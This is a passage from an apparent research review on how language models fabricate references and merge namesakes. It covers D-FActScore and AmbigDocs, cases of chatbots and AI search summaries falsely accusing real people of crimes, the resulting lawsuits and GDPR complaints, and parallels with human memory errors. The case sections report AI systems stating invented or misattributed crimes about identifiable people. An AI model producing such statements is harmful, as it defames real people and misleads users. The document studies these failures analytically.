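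Asking models directly avoids that problem. Topaz and colleagues took the 50 passages that had originally contained a fabricated reference and compared the models' titles with the original false ones. The average similarity was only 0.34, and the identifiers almost never matched, so the models were mostly producing new references instead of repeating false ones already in print. The researchers note that this does not establish that all the fabrications have the same cause.

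Researchers would have to question a model about the same paper in several ways to tell whether it never learned the details or failed to recall them. For example, they could ask it who wrote MuSR, or ask it to pick the right author list from among several wrong ones. The audits of references did not do this, so their rates measure how often models invent or misdescribe papers, but not how often the models had stored the right details.

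## Confusing people who share a name

A model can also write a false biography by combining true facts about different people who share a name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama 2 13B for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer named Dick Hanley, and the year of death is that of another Dick Hanley, a figure in American football. Readers will assume that both dates describe one man, although neither Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970.

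Conflation means merging facts about two or more real entities into one account. The sentence "Dick Hanley died in 1970" seems true when read alone, because one person with that name did die that year, but it is false if it follows a sentence about Dick Hanley the swimmer. A biography can therefore be false even though each of its sentences is true of someone with that name.

Confusing people who share a name usually produces a false claim about a real entity, because the text mainly describes one person and adds a few facts about another. If the facts are evenly divided, no real person fits the description much better than the others, and the subject resembles a chimeric fabrication.

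### Scoring facts by person

Researchers often grade long answers with a measure called FActScore. A program splits the text into short statements and checks each one against Wikipedia:

FActScore = statements that Wikipedia supports / all statements

It does not matter whose page supplies the support, so a merged biography can get full marks. Chiang and Lee's revised measure, D-FActScore, starts by grouping the statements that a reader would take to be about the same individual. It then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks the whole group against that person's page:

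D-FActScore = statements that their group's page supports / all statements

A short biography might read, "Dick Hanley was a swimmer. He was born in 1936 and died on 16 December 1970." A reader would take all three statements to be about one man, so they form one group, and the Dick Hanley who was a swimmer matches that group best.

| Statement | Page that supports it | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
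| He was a swimmer | The swimmer's | 1 | 1 |
| He was born in 1936 | The swimmer's | 1 | 1 |
| He died on 16 December 1970 | The football figure's | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 3/3 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |

If the text had said that the swimmer was born in 1936 and that another Dick Hanley died in 1970, a reader would recognize them as two different men. Each would have his own group and page, and both scores would be 100%.

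The revised score gives every statement the same weight. A biography with 20 statements would still score 95% if only the date of death came from the wrong man.

### The first measurements

Chiang and Lee seem to have been the first to measure this problem systematically. Their collection, AmbigBio, contains 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entries on average. For each name, they gave models five Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography based only on those. The passages kept their page titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which the models could use to tell the people apart. Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

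| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama's biographies nearly always seemed to describe one person, but on average they combined facts about 1.7 people. ChatGPT usually described the namesakes separately. Llama ranked above Tulu on FActScore because it copied more sentences from the passages, which raises FActScore. Tulu ranked higher on the revised score because it was better at distinguishing people who share a name.

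When a program scored biographies for all 500 names, Llama 2 70B did barely better than the 13B version, with 86.4% against 86.0%. The program was more lenient than the annotators, giving Llama 2 13B 86.4% on texts they had scored at 78.4%, but it ranked the three models in the same order.

### Where a text changes person

One biography in the study begins with John Hemming, a historian and explorer born in Vancouver in 1935. It then says that he studied at Clapham Grammar School, which is true of a second John Hemming, and took a physics degree at Magdalen College, Oxford, which is true of a third. Nothing in the text shows that these are different people. The biography scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

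In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) call a statement an entity switch point when it draws on facts about one person after sentences that were all about another. They found that automatic fact-checking was least accurate at these points.

Gunjal and Durrett studied 726 statements from Chiang and Lee's annotated biographies. A checker given only "Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" may accept it because a different athlete with that name did, although the biography was about Ann Jansson the footballer. Gunjal and Durrett therefore had GPT-4 add just enough detail to identify the subject, such as "the Swedish footballer". This raised the checker's overall accuracy from 68.7% to 74.7%. The checker still misjudged most of the statements that human annotators had rejected, though its accuracy on these rose from 22.4% to 38.8%.

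Accuracy dropped sharply at the switch point for every method tested. It was much higher when the model that rewrote the statements also had Wikipedia's descriptions of the people who shared the name. That model apparently needed information about who the candidates were, which the biography did not contain.

### Merging with the documents at hand

Chiang and Lee supplied the passages, so their results already show that conflation is not only a fault of stored memory. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tests the same failure more clearly. It contains 36,098 questions about names shared by several people, places or other things, and models were given documents containing an answer for each namesake. One question asked when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930.

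Answers to a question about people who share a name can be sorted into five types. A complete answer gives every fact with the right full name, and a partial answer does this for only some of the people. An ambiguous answer gives one fact without identifying the person it describes, and a merged answer gives several facts without separating the people. In the fifth type, the model gives no answer.

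They also give each answer a score:

score = average over the people of (share of the answer's words present × share of the distinguishing name's words present)

For Felix Grundy, the distinguishing name is "Felix", because both men share the rest.

| Model | What it answered | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Both terms, each with the right full name | Complete | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | Felix Grundy's term, with the full name | Partial | 0.5 |
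| Llama 2 13B | "Senator Grundy" served from 1829 to 1838 | Ambiguous | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | "Senator Grundy" served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838 | Merged | 0 |

Llama 2 7B gave both terms correctly but turned two senators into one, who returned to the Senate a century before first serving there.

When every document was relevant and the prompt contained no worked examples, GPT-4 had the best average, 0.473 on a sample of 500 questions. When Lee and colleagues gave the models a document about only one of the people, every model scored between 0.70 and 0.80. So the models could usually find the fact, but had trouble when several people shared the name. Not all of the drop comes from merging, because an answer that leaves someone out also loses points, and GPT-3.5 often gave only one of the correct answers.

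Two worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's average to 0.647 and its share of complete answers by 20 points, to 58%. Chiang and Lee had found no benefit from examples with ambiguous names, but their examples described only one of the people who shared a name. Lee and colleagues' examples may have worked because they included all of them.

### Recent models and little-known names

All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer studies measure related problems rather than repeating the experiments. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models that could search for information. One question asks which actor from the film *Heat* has won an Academy Award, although several films have that title. GPT-5 gave exactly the right set of answers to 13% of the questions with an ambiguous name and 21% of the others. Ambiguity may explain the gap, but the low scores on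 both show that the questions were hard for other reasons too.

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, about 4,685 people and things, ranging from famous to obscure. Each prompt contained a name and a short description, such as "Wei Zhang, who is a professor of mathematics at MIT working on PDEs". Li and Shi instructed the models to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the entity. The models had no search tool.

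Li and Shi's measure, NameRank, is the share of the 36 models that state at least one specific, true fact about a person that the prompt did not reveal. Facts about a namesake do not count. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 0.12, meaning about four of the 36 models recognised a typical medallist.

One group of models often replied "unknown" to unfamiliar names, while another never declined and always produced a confident biography, often of the wrong person. Of about 128,000 replies that were not refusals, a third contained no specific fact that the judge, a Gemini model, could credit. Some of these replies were vague, and others described invented lives. Li and Shi do not report how many contained true facts about a namesake, so their study cannot show how common conflation is.

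It does suggest that common names cause difficulty. Some of the most convincing false biographies were of little-known researchers with common names. Li and Shi also cite earlier work by Li, in which models recognised researchers with common East Asian surnames about half as often as others. A model may have trouble working out which facts belong to which Wei Zhang, or may have read less about each of them in English.

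Sometimes a request does not make clear which person the user means. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) treats these cases as true ambiguity, because the model can resolve them only by asking the user. A mistake can do more harm when a model acts on a name, since it might cancel the wrong person's meeting. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that collects an expert's public work, checks whether a name is ambiguous before it searches, to avoid combining an economist's work with a basketball coach's.

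### Same name, similar name, same field

Language models can confuse people who have the same name, have similar names or work in the same field, but probably for different reasons.

Exact namesakes share every token of their name. Geva and colleagues found that models gather facts about a subject at the last token of its name, so facts about both Dick Hanleys may collect in the same place. The model then has only the surrounding words to distinguish them. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) similarly note in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* that models learn from names as they appear in text, without the identification numbers that a database uses to keep namesakes apart. If one namesake appears far more often in the training text, knowledge overshadowing could lead the model to favour that person's facts. If one has a criminal record, a model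 that merges the two may attribute the crimes to the other.

If this explanation is right, a few words of context should help, and some evidence suggests they do. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's hidden states for the same entity tend to cluster together, apart from those for other entities. When Hu and colleagues built a database from GPT-5.1's stored knowledge, they attached a short description to each entry, such as "a 2005 historical drama thriller film" for *Munich*, and included it when they asked the model for more facts. The database distinguishes 131,990 entities that share 41,275 names.

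The confusion may also come from the training text. Databases of research papers sometimes credit a paper to the wrong person. *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had only limited success at spotting such mistakes. A model trained on a record that merges two people could repeat the error.

People with similar names might interfere with each other in a model. Kaplan and colleagues found this kind of interference when they taught a model about invented places with realistic names, but they did not test people. Hu and colleagues offer indirect evidence. When their system matched a new mention to an existing entry, two of the 100 matches they checked were wrong when the names were the same, and nine of 100 were wrong when the names differed. The samples are small, and the system was deciding whether two names meant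 the same thing, not recalling facts. "Senator Grundy" is a borderline case, because the senators' full names differ but the question used only the shared part.

When a model confuses people linked by a field or an event, their names may be quite different, so the more likely cause is the kind of association that Cheang and colleagues studied. For example, DeepSeek-V3 misattributed Yi Tay's paper on scaling laws. A model might also confuse two people involved in the same trial this way.

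*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested recent models on 2,925 questions that asked them to choose between two scientists. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two. For a GPT model at a high reasoning setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the rest. For a Claude model at a low setting, the rates were 17.4% and 34.2%. Perhaps models have learned enough about famous scientists to rule them out. Chiang and Lee found little effect of fame among namesakes. When a biography covered only one of the people in the passages, models chose the person with the most-viewed Wikipedia page only 45–55% of the time.

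## Crimes and misdeeds attributed to real people

Language models and AI search tools have generated false claims that real people committed crimes. Some of these claims merge two people who share a name, some come from a case in which the person had a role other than perpetrator, and others seem to have no source.

The usual way to diagnose these errors is to look for a real event that fits the accusation. If the details match somebody else, the error is probably a mix-up. If nobody finds a match, the model most likely invented the accusation, but this conclusion is less certain because the match may be in a text nobody has checked. Researchers have not tested the models' internal activity in any of the cases below.

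| Person or company | False or disputed accusation | Likely origin | Answer drew on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters, US radio host | Embezzlement | Invention | Stored knowledge |
| Jonathan Turley, US law professor | Sexual harassment | Invention | Stored knowledge |
| Robby Starbuck, US activist | Sexual assault and other crimes | Invention, by his account | Unclear |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen, private citizen in Norway | Murder of two sons | Invented crime with true personal details | Stored knowledge |
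| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | Prison for bribery | Reversed role | Stored knowledge |
| Martin Bernklau, German court reporter | Child abuse and fraud | Reversed role | Web pages |
| James Keene, US author | Life sentence for murder | Reversed role | Web pages |
| Jeffery Battle, US aerospace educator | Seditious conspiracy | Nearly identical name | Web pages |
| Ashley MacIsaac, Canadian fiddler | Sex offences | Shared surname | Web pages |
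| Two German publishers | Scams | Confusion with other companies | Web pages |
| Wolf River Electric, US solar company | Deceptive sales | Confusion with other companies | Web pages |

### Accusations that match nothing

The Walters case is unusually well documented because the lawyers had logs of the conversation. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives one side's account, but it relies on those logs and on sworn testimony.

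In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington State. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat, had just filed it. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then started a new conversation and gave only a link. ChatGPT had no internet access and replied that it could not retrieve documents.

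When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT described a different lawsuit, in which an unnamed treasurer had embezzled the foundation's money. When he asked once more whether it could read the document, it answered yes and named Mark Walters as the defendant. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, Walters says ChatGPT eventually supplied the full text of this non-existent complaint. Riehl looked up the complaint's case number and found it belonged to an unrelated case.

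The embezzlement lawsuit is an invented entity attached to real people, and an unusually clear error from ignorance for a case outside a laboratory. The model had limited knowledge of events after 2021, the foundation sued in 2023, and the model could not open the link.

Walters's name may not have been random, however. The link contained the foundation's web address and the word "Complaint", and Walters acts as a spokesperson for the foundation. The model could have learned to associate him with the foundation in training, and so named him as the defendant in the invented story. Riehl and Walters entered the same prompts the next day and did not get the same error, so the model did not consistently connect him with embezzlement.

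Turley's case looks similar. In April 2023, *The Washington Post* reported that another law professor, Eugene Volokh, had asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by law professors, with quotations from newspapers. One example accused Turley of harassing a student on a trip to Alaska and cited a 2018 *Post* article. The article did not exist, and Turley had never taught at the university named in the answer. The request for quotations may have contributed, since Naboulsi found that models fabricate far more references when a prompt asks for them.

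Starbuck's case is harder to diagnose. In *Complaint*, Starbuck (2025) accuses Google of spreading lies about him for nearly two years. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists the 22 statements Starbuck is suing over, all from August to October 2025. They include claims that he has a criminal conviction and that he abused an ex-wife. Starbuck says he has no such conviction and no ex-wife. Mediaite's *Lawsuit Accuses Google's AI of Fabricating News Articles That Never Existed* quotes him describing a link to a *Rolling Stone* article that also doesn't exist.

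Google told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them "hallucinate", according to a Reuters report (Brittain, 2025). Google does not argue that the statements are true. Without seeing the prompts, an outsider can't tell how much they contributed to the statements.

One of the accusations may have a different origin. Four of the 22 statements placed Starbuck at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Meta chatbot had made the same false claim. Two companies' systems are unlikely to have invented the same claim independently. Both may have learned to associate conservative activists with the riot, or false text about Starbuck may have existed online.

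### True details around an invented crime

Holmen, who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The crime never happened, but ChatGPT correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, Trondheim. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. Noyb said it had searched newspaper archives for someone else who fitted the story and found nobody.

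The true details suggest that the model had stored something about Holmen, but they could also be lucky guesses. About one in 26 people in Norway lives in Trondheim, and roughly one in eight families with three children has three boys. If a model had already generated three children and guessed the town in proportion to population, it would get both the town and the children's sexes right about once in 200 attempts. That is unlikely for one person, but many people ask chatbots about themselves, and those who get a disturbing and partly accurate answer are the most likely to complain. The evidence that the model invented the crime is fairly strong, but the evidence that it had stored facts about Holmen's family is weaker.

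### Involved in the case, but not the culprit

Hood worked for a company connected with Australia's central bank and reported that people there were bribing foreign officials to win contracts for printing banknotes. ChatGPT generated claims that he was one of the guilty and had gone to prison. He threatened to sue in 2023 but later dropped the matter.

The bribery, the company and Hood's involvement were all real, so the model had very likely learned to associate Hood with the scandal. Cheang and colleagues would probably expect such an error to depend strongly on his name. It is less certain that this was an error despite knowledge, because nobody published a test of whether the same model could identify him as the whistleblower when asked differently.

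Bernklau had spent years reporting on criminal trials in southern Germany. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot, which searches the web, said he had committed crimes like those he had covered. Copilot may have taken his byline for the name of the criminal because it appeared near descriptions of crimes. This explanation fits the error well, although Microsoft has not confirmed it.

Keene's case is more complicated because he did go to prison. He was serving ten years for a marijuana-related conspiracy when the FBI offered to free him if he befriended Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and got information from him. Keene's memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* reports that he is suing Google over AI-generated claims that he is a convicted murderer serving a life sentence.

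Some of the alleged claims fit Hall closely. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny about the latest filing, quotes an AI Overview (a summary Google places above its search results) that placed Keene in Butner, North Carolina, serving life without parole. Hall is serving that sentence in prison there. A random guess would be unlikely to produce Butner, so the details very probably came from text about Hall.

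Keene says that Google also described the sentence as punishment for murdering three women, which fits neither man's record. Hall was convicted of kidnapping, and no court has convicted him of murder. In another alleged Overview, Keene was sentenced to ten years in 1996 for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". The date and length match his real sentence, but he denies any weapons offence. The alleged outputs therefore seem to combine facts about Hall, a conviction that neither man has, and a distorted version of Keene's own past.

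### The wrong person or company

Battle, an educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. The summary described the educator's career, then introduced the other man's prison sentence with the word "However". This is the clearest mix-up because each half of the summary describes an identifiable man, and only the word "However" connects them.

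MacIsaac's case is a little less certain. The OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) records that an AI summary falsely labelled him a sex offender and that he lost a concert. Canadian news reports traced the claim to articles about another man in the region with the same surname. If those reports are right, a shared surname and region were enough to cause the confusion.

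The same error affects companies. In Minnesota, an AI Overview claimed that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River Electric over its sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. In Germany, people who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond together with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, got an Overview that began by confirming the suspicion. The Munich Regional Court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud, the only diagnosis here to come from a court.

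The question may have mattered in Munich as well. Someone who searches for a company's name and "scam" half assumes there is a scam, and Jung and Gonen found that models invent more when a question assumes its subject exists.

### Stored knowledge and retrieved pages

In these cases, most of the accusations that match no real event came from models answering from stored knowledge, and most of the mix-ups between people came from tools that search the web. Without web pages to draw on, a model has to fill in any missing details itself. A search tool uses real pages, but a page about one person often names several others, and the tool can confuse them.

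The pattern is weak evidence, though. There are only eleven cases, and all of them came to light because someone complained, sued or alerted a journalist. Mix-ups are also easier to trace when the source is an article on the web. An accusation that looks invented could contain details from an article in the training data that nobody has identified. A search tool's summary can also combine retrieved text with what the model learned in training, and Hood's case shows that learned knowledge can produce a mix-up without any retrieval.

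A system that searches for sources can still repeat an invention. After ChatGPT invented an accusation against Turley, Bing misread an article in which he denied it and cited that article while repeating the accusation.

### What American courts have decided

Under US law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled against Walters and for OpenAI on this point and two others, which the law firm Haynes Boone describes as three independent grounds.

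Cason's first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. AEI, a think tank, quotes her as noting that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the link. She also found neither negligence nor actual malice. ABA Journal reports that she held a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Finally, Walters had admitted he suffered no harm.

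The ruling gives little indication of how courts would decide stronger cases. Riehl had the real complaint, knew Walters and soon established that the story was false. Even so, he testified that he briefly suspected ChatGPT was describing some other lawsuit against Walters. A reader with less information might have believed the story. Goldman argues in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if warnings like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this type are pointless.

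Other judges have not gone that far. On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case in Delaware. She did not decide whether his allegations were true, because at this stage a Delaware court accepts a plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether the plaintiff could win. Adams pointed out that Cason had ruled after both sides exchanged evidence, including evidence about the warnings. In Starbuck's case, the court did not yet know what warnings Google's users had seen.

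Another difference is that OpenAI first heard of the error when Walters sued, while Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. If the people responsible for the system knew about the falsehoods and did nothing, that could help prove actual malice.

Adams also accepted, for now, two pieces of evidence from the chatbot itself. Starbuck says it produced answers stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against people like him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system he accuses of constantly making things up. Adams replied that these answers were at least possibly true. They are very weak evidence of what happened inside Google, since a language model can produce an exact number about its users as easily as a stranger's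 birthday. Starbuck will need Google's records to prove either claim.

According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of Keene's suit proceed in September 2026 and treated it as a disputed fact whether users had seen a disclaimer. In an amended complaint filed on 14 October, Keene alleges that Google privately apologised in 2025 but that its Overviews still contained false claims about him in late September 2026.

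These questions remain untested in most of the other cases. In 2024, a federal court sent Battle's dispute with Microsoft to arbitration. The federal courts appear to have returned Wolf River's case to Minnesota's state courts without ruling on the merits. MacIsaac has filed suit. Starbuck dropped an earlier case against Meta.

### The Munich injunction

The Munich Regional Court went further than the American courts by holding Google responsible for what its system had written. It rejected a comparison with ordinary search results, which list other people's statements. The Overview contained "independent, new, and substantive statements", some of which appeared in none of the results. The court reasoned that only Google could correct these statements, because suing the websites would not change claims they had never made.

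ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the court granted a temporary injunction and ruled that free speech did not protect the statements because an algorithm had produced them. Google announced that it would appeal. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) covered the company's response in June. The decision was not yet final at that point, and other German courts may rule differently.

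### Data protection complaints

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation offers a different legal route. It requires organisations that process personal data to keep it accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected or erased. Holmen's complaint relies on the accuracy rule. Someone who complains under the regulation does not have to show that anyone believed the accusation, which was one of the points on which Walters lost.

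noyb had already filed a complaint in Austria in April 2024 about a far less serious error, a public figure's wrong date of birth. It said that OpenAI had refused to correct the date and could only block information about the person more broadly. The two complaints show how little the type of error matters under this law. An invented murder and a wrong birthday are both inaccurate personal data, and so is a conviction that belongs to someone else. Both documents set out noyb's interpretation of the regulation, which is not the same as a regulator's finding.

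OpenAI later let ChatGPT search the web. noyb acknowledged that the chatbot no longer called Holmen a murderer, but objected that the false information might still be in the model's weights. This is hard to prove or disprove. If the model invented the murder when asked and had never stored it, the weights contain no false record to delete.

### Whether the law distinguishes invention from mix-up

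Lawyers notice the difference between invented and misremembered facts. Reason's headline describes two newer American lawsuits as "alleging mischaracterization rather than outright hallucination", but its writer counts them in the same series as the earlier ones. Judges have not so far made liability depend on the distinction. They have asked who made the statement, who could have believed it, what the company knew and whether anyone suffered harm.

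The first of those questions is the most relevant to the distinction between inventions and mix-ups. Section 230, an American law, generally protects websites from liability for content that other people supply. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Volokh, argues that this protection does not cover content an AI system generates. A company might have a defence if its system accurately repeated a false article. But a system that reports one man's criminal sentence as another's has made a new statement, even if every part came from a real page. The Munich court reasoned similarly. On this view, a mix-up is as much the company's own statement as an invention is.

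Invention could matter more when a plaintiff has to prove fault. Adams noted that courts have treated fabricated sources as evidence of actual malice, and counted Starbuck's allegation of invented articles in his favour. That reasoning suits journalists, who know when they have made up a source, but it applies poorly to a language model, which can invent a *Rolling Stone* article without anyone at Google knowing. Repeated false citations after a complaint would be better evidence, but mainly because the complaint would have alerted Google to the problem.

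The kind of error also affects what a plaintiff can prove. Keene can point to Hall's public record to explain a claim about Butner, and a company that receives such a complaint can check which page its system misread. Walters could not get ChatGPT to repeat its accusation the next day. An invention that appears once, in one person's conversation, may leave no evidence beyond that person's screen and the company's logs. This may be why evidence about who received the statements is so important in Starbuck's case. Adams expects that showing this "may prove challenging".

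## What research on human memory explains

Psychologists classified memory errors long before language models existed, and some of their categories seem to fit models' mistakes. But errors that look alike can have different causes and need different remedies, so a comparison between human and model errors may hold for the output, the cause or the remedy without holding for all three.

### Seven kinds of memory error

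Schacter (1999), in *The Seven Sins of Memory*, divided human memory errors into seven kinds. Three are forms of forgetting, three distort what a person remembers, and one is an inability to forget. Schacter was writing only about people, so the comparisons with models below are loose.

| "Sin" | In people | Nearest error in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Transience | Memories become harder to reach over time | Losing old facts during fine-tuning, although time alone has no effect |
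| Absent-mindedness | Poor attention leaves a weak memory | Failing to use a fact that the training text stated in only one form |
| Blocking | A person knows a word but cannot produce it | An error despite knowledge |
| Misattribution | A person links a memory to the wrong time, place or person | Merging two namesakes, or crediting a real paper to the wrong author |
| Suggestibility | A leading question adds a false detail | Accepting a false premise in the prompt |
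| Bias | Present beliefs distort memories of the past | Giving a common answer where a rarer one is right |
| Persistence | Unwanted memories keep returning | Nothing close |

### Knowing the answer but not producing it

The best-studied form of blocking is the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people cannot produce a word but feel sure they know it. According to Schacter, they find about half of these words within about a minute. In a diary study by Reason and Lucas, related but wrong words kept coming to mind in more than half of cases. Jones and Langford gave people the definition of a rare word along with another word, and caused more tip-of-the-tongue states when the second word was related to the rare one than when it was unrelated.

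Knowledge overshadowing in models may have a similar cause, since a stronger association displaces the right answer. But a person in this state knows that something is missing, whereas Llama 3.1 8B simply answered "Arctic fox". Hints can bring back memories that people seemed to have lost, much as rewording a question can get a model to produce a fact it has stored.

Psychologists have also debated whether forgotten memories are still stored. Schacter thinks that failed retrieval explains much forgetting but that people probably lose some memories altogether. Hints help people recall some forgotten memories, but that does not show that the others are still stored. Similarly, recovering some of a model's missing answers does not show that it has stored the rest.

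The Moses illusion, in which people overlook the wrong name in a question about Noah's ark, is another failure to use knowledge. The mistake probably goes unnoticed because Moses fits the question well enough. In the re-elicitation test, the borrowed term "semantic illusion" covers a wider range of errors. Falcon 40B's acceptance of a meeting between Nietzsche and Watt is a closer match to the Moses illusion because that question also contains the mistake. The two errors clearly look alike, but it is less certain that they have the same cause, because nobody checked whether Falcon had learned the dates that rule out the meeting.

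### Familiar names and missing sources

One form of misattribution resembles the false familiarity found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Schacter describes experiments in which Jacoby and colleagues showed people a list of famous and unknown names. A day later, people often judged unknown names from the list, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, to be famous. They hardly ever did so right after reading it. By the next day they had forgotten where they had seen the names, but the names still seemed familiar.

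When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper, it also seems to have treated a familiar name as a sign that it had more information about him. The two errors seem to have similar but not identical causes. The people in the experiment were wrong about why a name was familiar, whereas Karpathy is well known and the model lacked only information about a paper he had written.

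*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) proposed a general account of how people judge where their memories come from. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia article with the same title, explain that a memory usually has no label identifying its source. People infer the source from features such as visual detail, which is usually richer in memories of real events than of imagined ones. The same process produces both right and wrong judgements. For example, people who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it.

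Such errors can lead to false accusations. Schacter recounts how a woman accused the psychologist Donald Thomson of raping her, although he was giving a live television interview at the time of the attack. She had been watching the interview just beforehand. As in Copilot's accusation against Martin Bernklau, the court reporter, someone connected with the scene was named as the culprit. But the woman had confused two experiences, while Copilot was probably misreading web pages.

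Models, like human memory, seem to lack source labels. Pham and colleagues' models, for example, had no way to distinguish a true biography from a false one that conflicted with it. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) describes some model errors as "source amnesia". In its example, a Llama 2 model described detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then cited a non-existent paper as its source.

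The term fits this example poorly. A person with source amnesia learned something from a real source and forgot which one. The model had probably learned about detritivores from many texts, so it had no single source to forget, and it answered with an invented paper. Berberette and colleagues offer their terms as metaphors, which they hope will suggest better remedies.

Israel and Schacter found that people falsely recognized fewer words when they had studied the words alongside pictures. They expected to remember a picture with each word, so they doubted a false memory that came without one. A model could use a similar check only if its true and false answers differed in some way it could detect. Cheang and colleagues found only weak differences between true answers and associated errors.

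### Remembering a word that was not on the list

The best-known laboratory test of false memory is the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task. People study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", all related to a missing word, here "sleep", which is called the lure. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, read six of these lists to 36 students. The students wrote down the lure for 40% of the lists. In a later recognition test, they said they had heard 84% of the lures, almost the same as for words that were on the lists (86%), but only 2% of unrelated words. In a second experiment with 24 lists, the rate of false recall was 55%.

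The errors are predictable. In the original 1959 study, Deese measured how often the words on a list made other people think of the lure. The correlation between this measure and false recall was 0.87. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott found that lists differ greatly in how often they produce the error, so there is no single human rate to compare a model with.

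Three studies have adapted the task to AI systems, with apparently conflicting results. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) concluded that larger models are not susceptible to the human error. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reported that models are susceptible, as people are. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) reported an error rate close to the human rate.

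| Who or what took the test | Lures accepted | Other unseen words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Roediger and McDermott's students | 84% | 2% (unrelated words) |
| De Langis and colleagues: three larger models | 0–1.1% | 0% |
| De Langis and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| De Langis and colleagues: Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| De Langis and colleagues: Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Cao and colleagues: GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
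| Cao and colleagues: Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | 0% | Not reported |
| Ray Barman and colleagues: text similarity | 58.3% | 0% (by choice of threshold) |

The first two studies of models disagree less than their conclusions suggest. GPT-4.1's result, which Cao and colleagues describe as highly consistent with the human one, was in the same direction but much smaller. The gap between lures and other unseen words was about 6 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 82 for the students. The two smaller models in their study did not make the error.

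Both studies put the word lists in the prompt. A model can draw on every word of its prompt while it answers, so the task is more like checking a written list than remembering one. De Langis and colleagues call the comparison between memory in models and people "inherently flawed".

Ray Barman and colleagues used an embedding model instead of asking a model questions. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers measured how similar each lure was to the words on its list, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. A lure counted as falsely remembered if its similarity passed 0.82, a threshold they chose because no unrelated word passed it.

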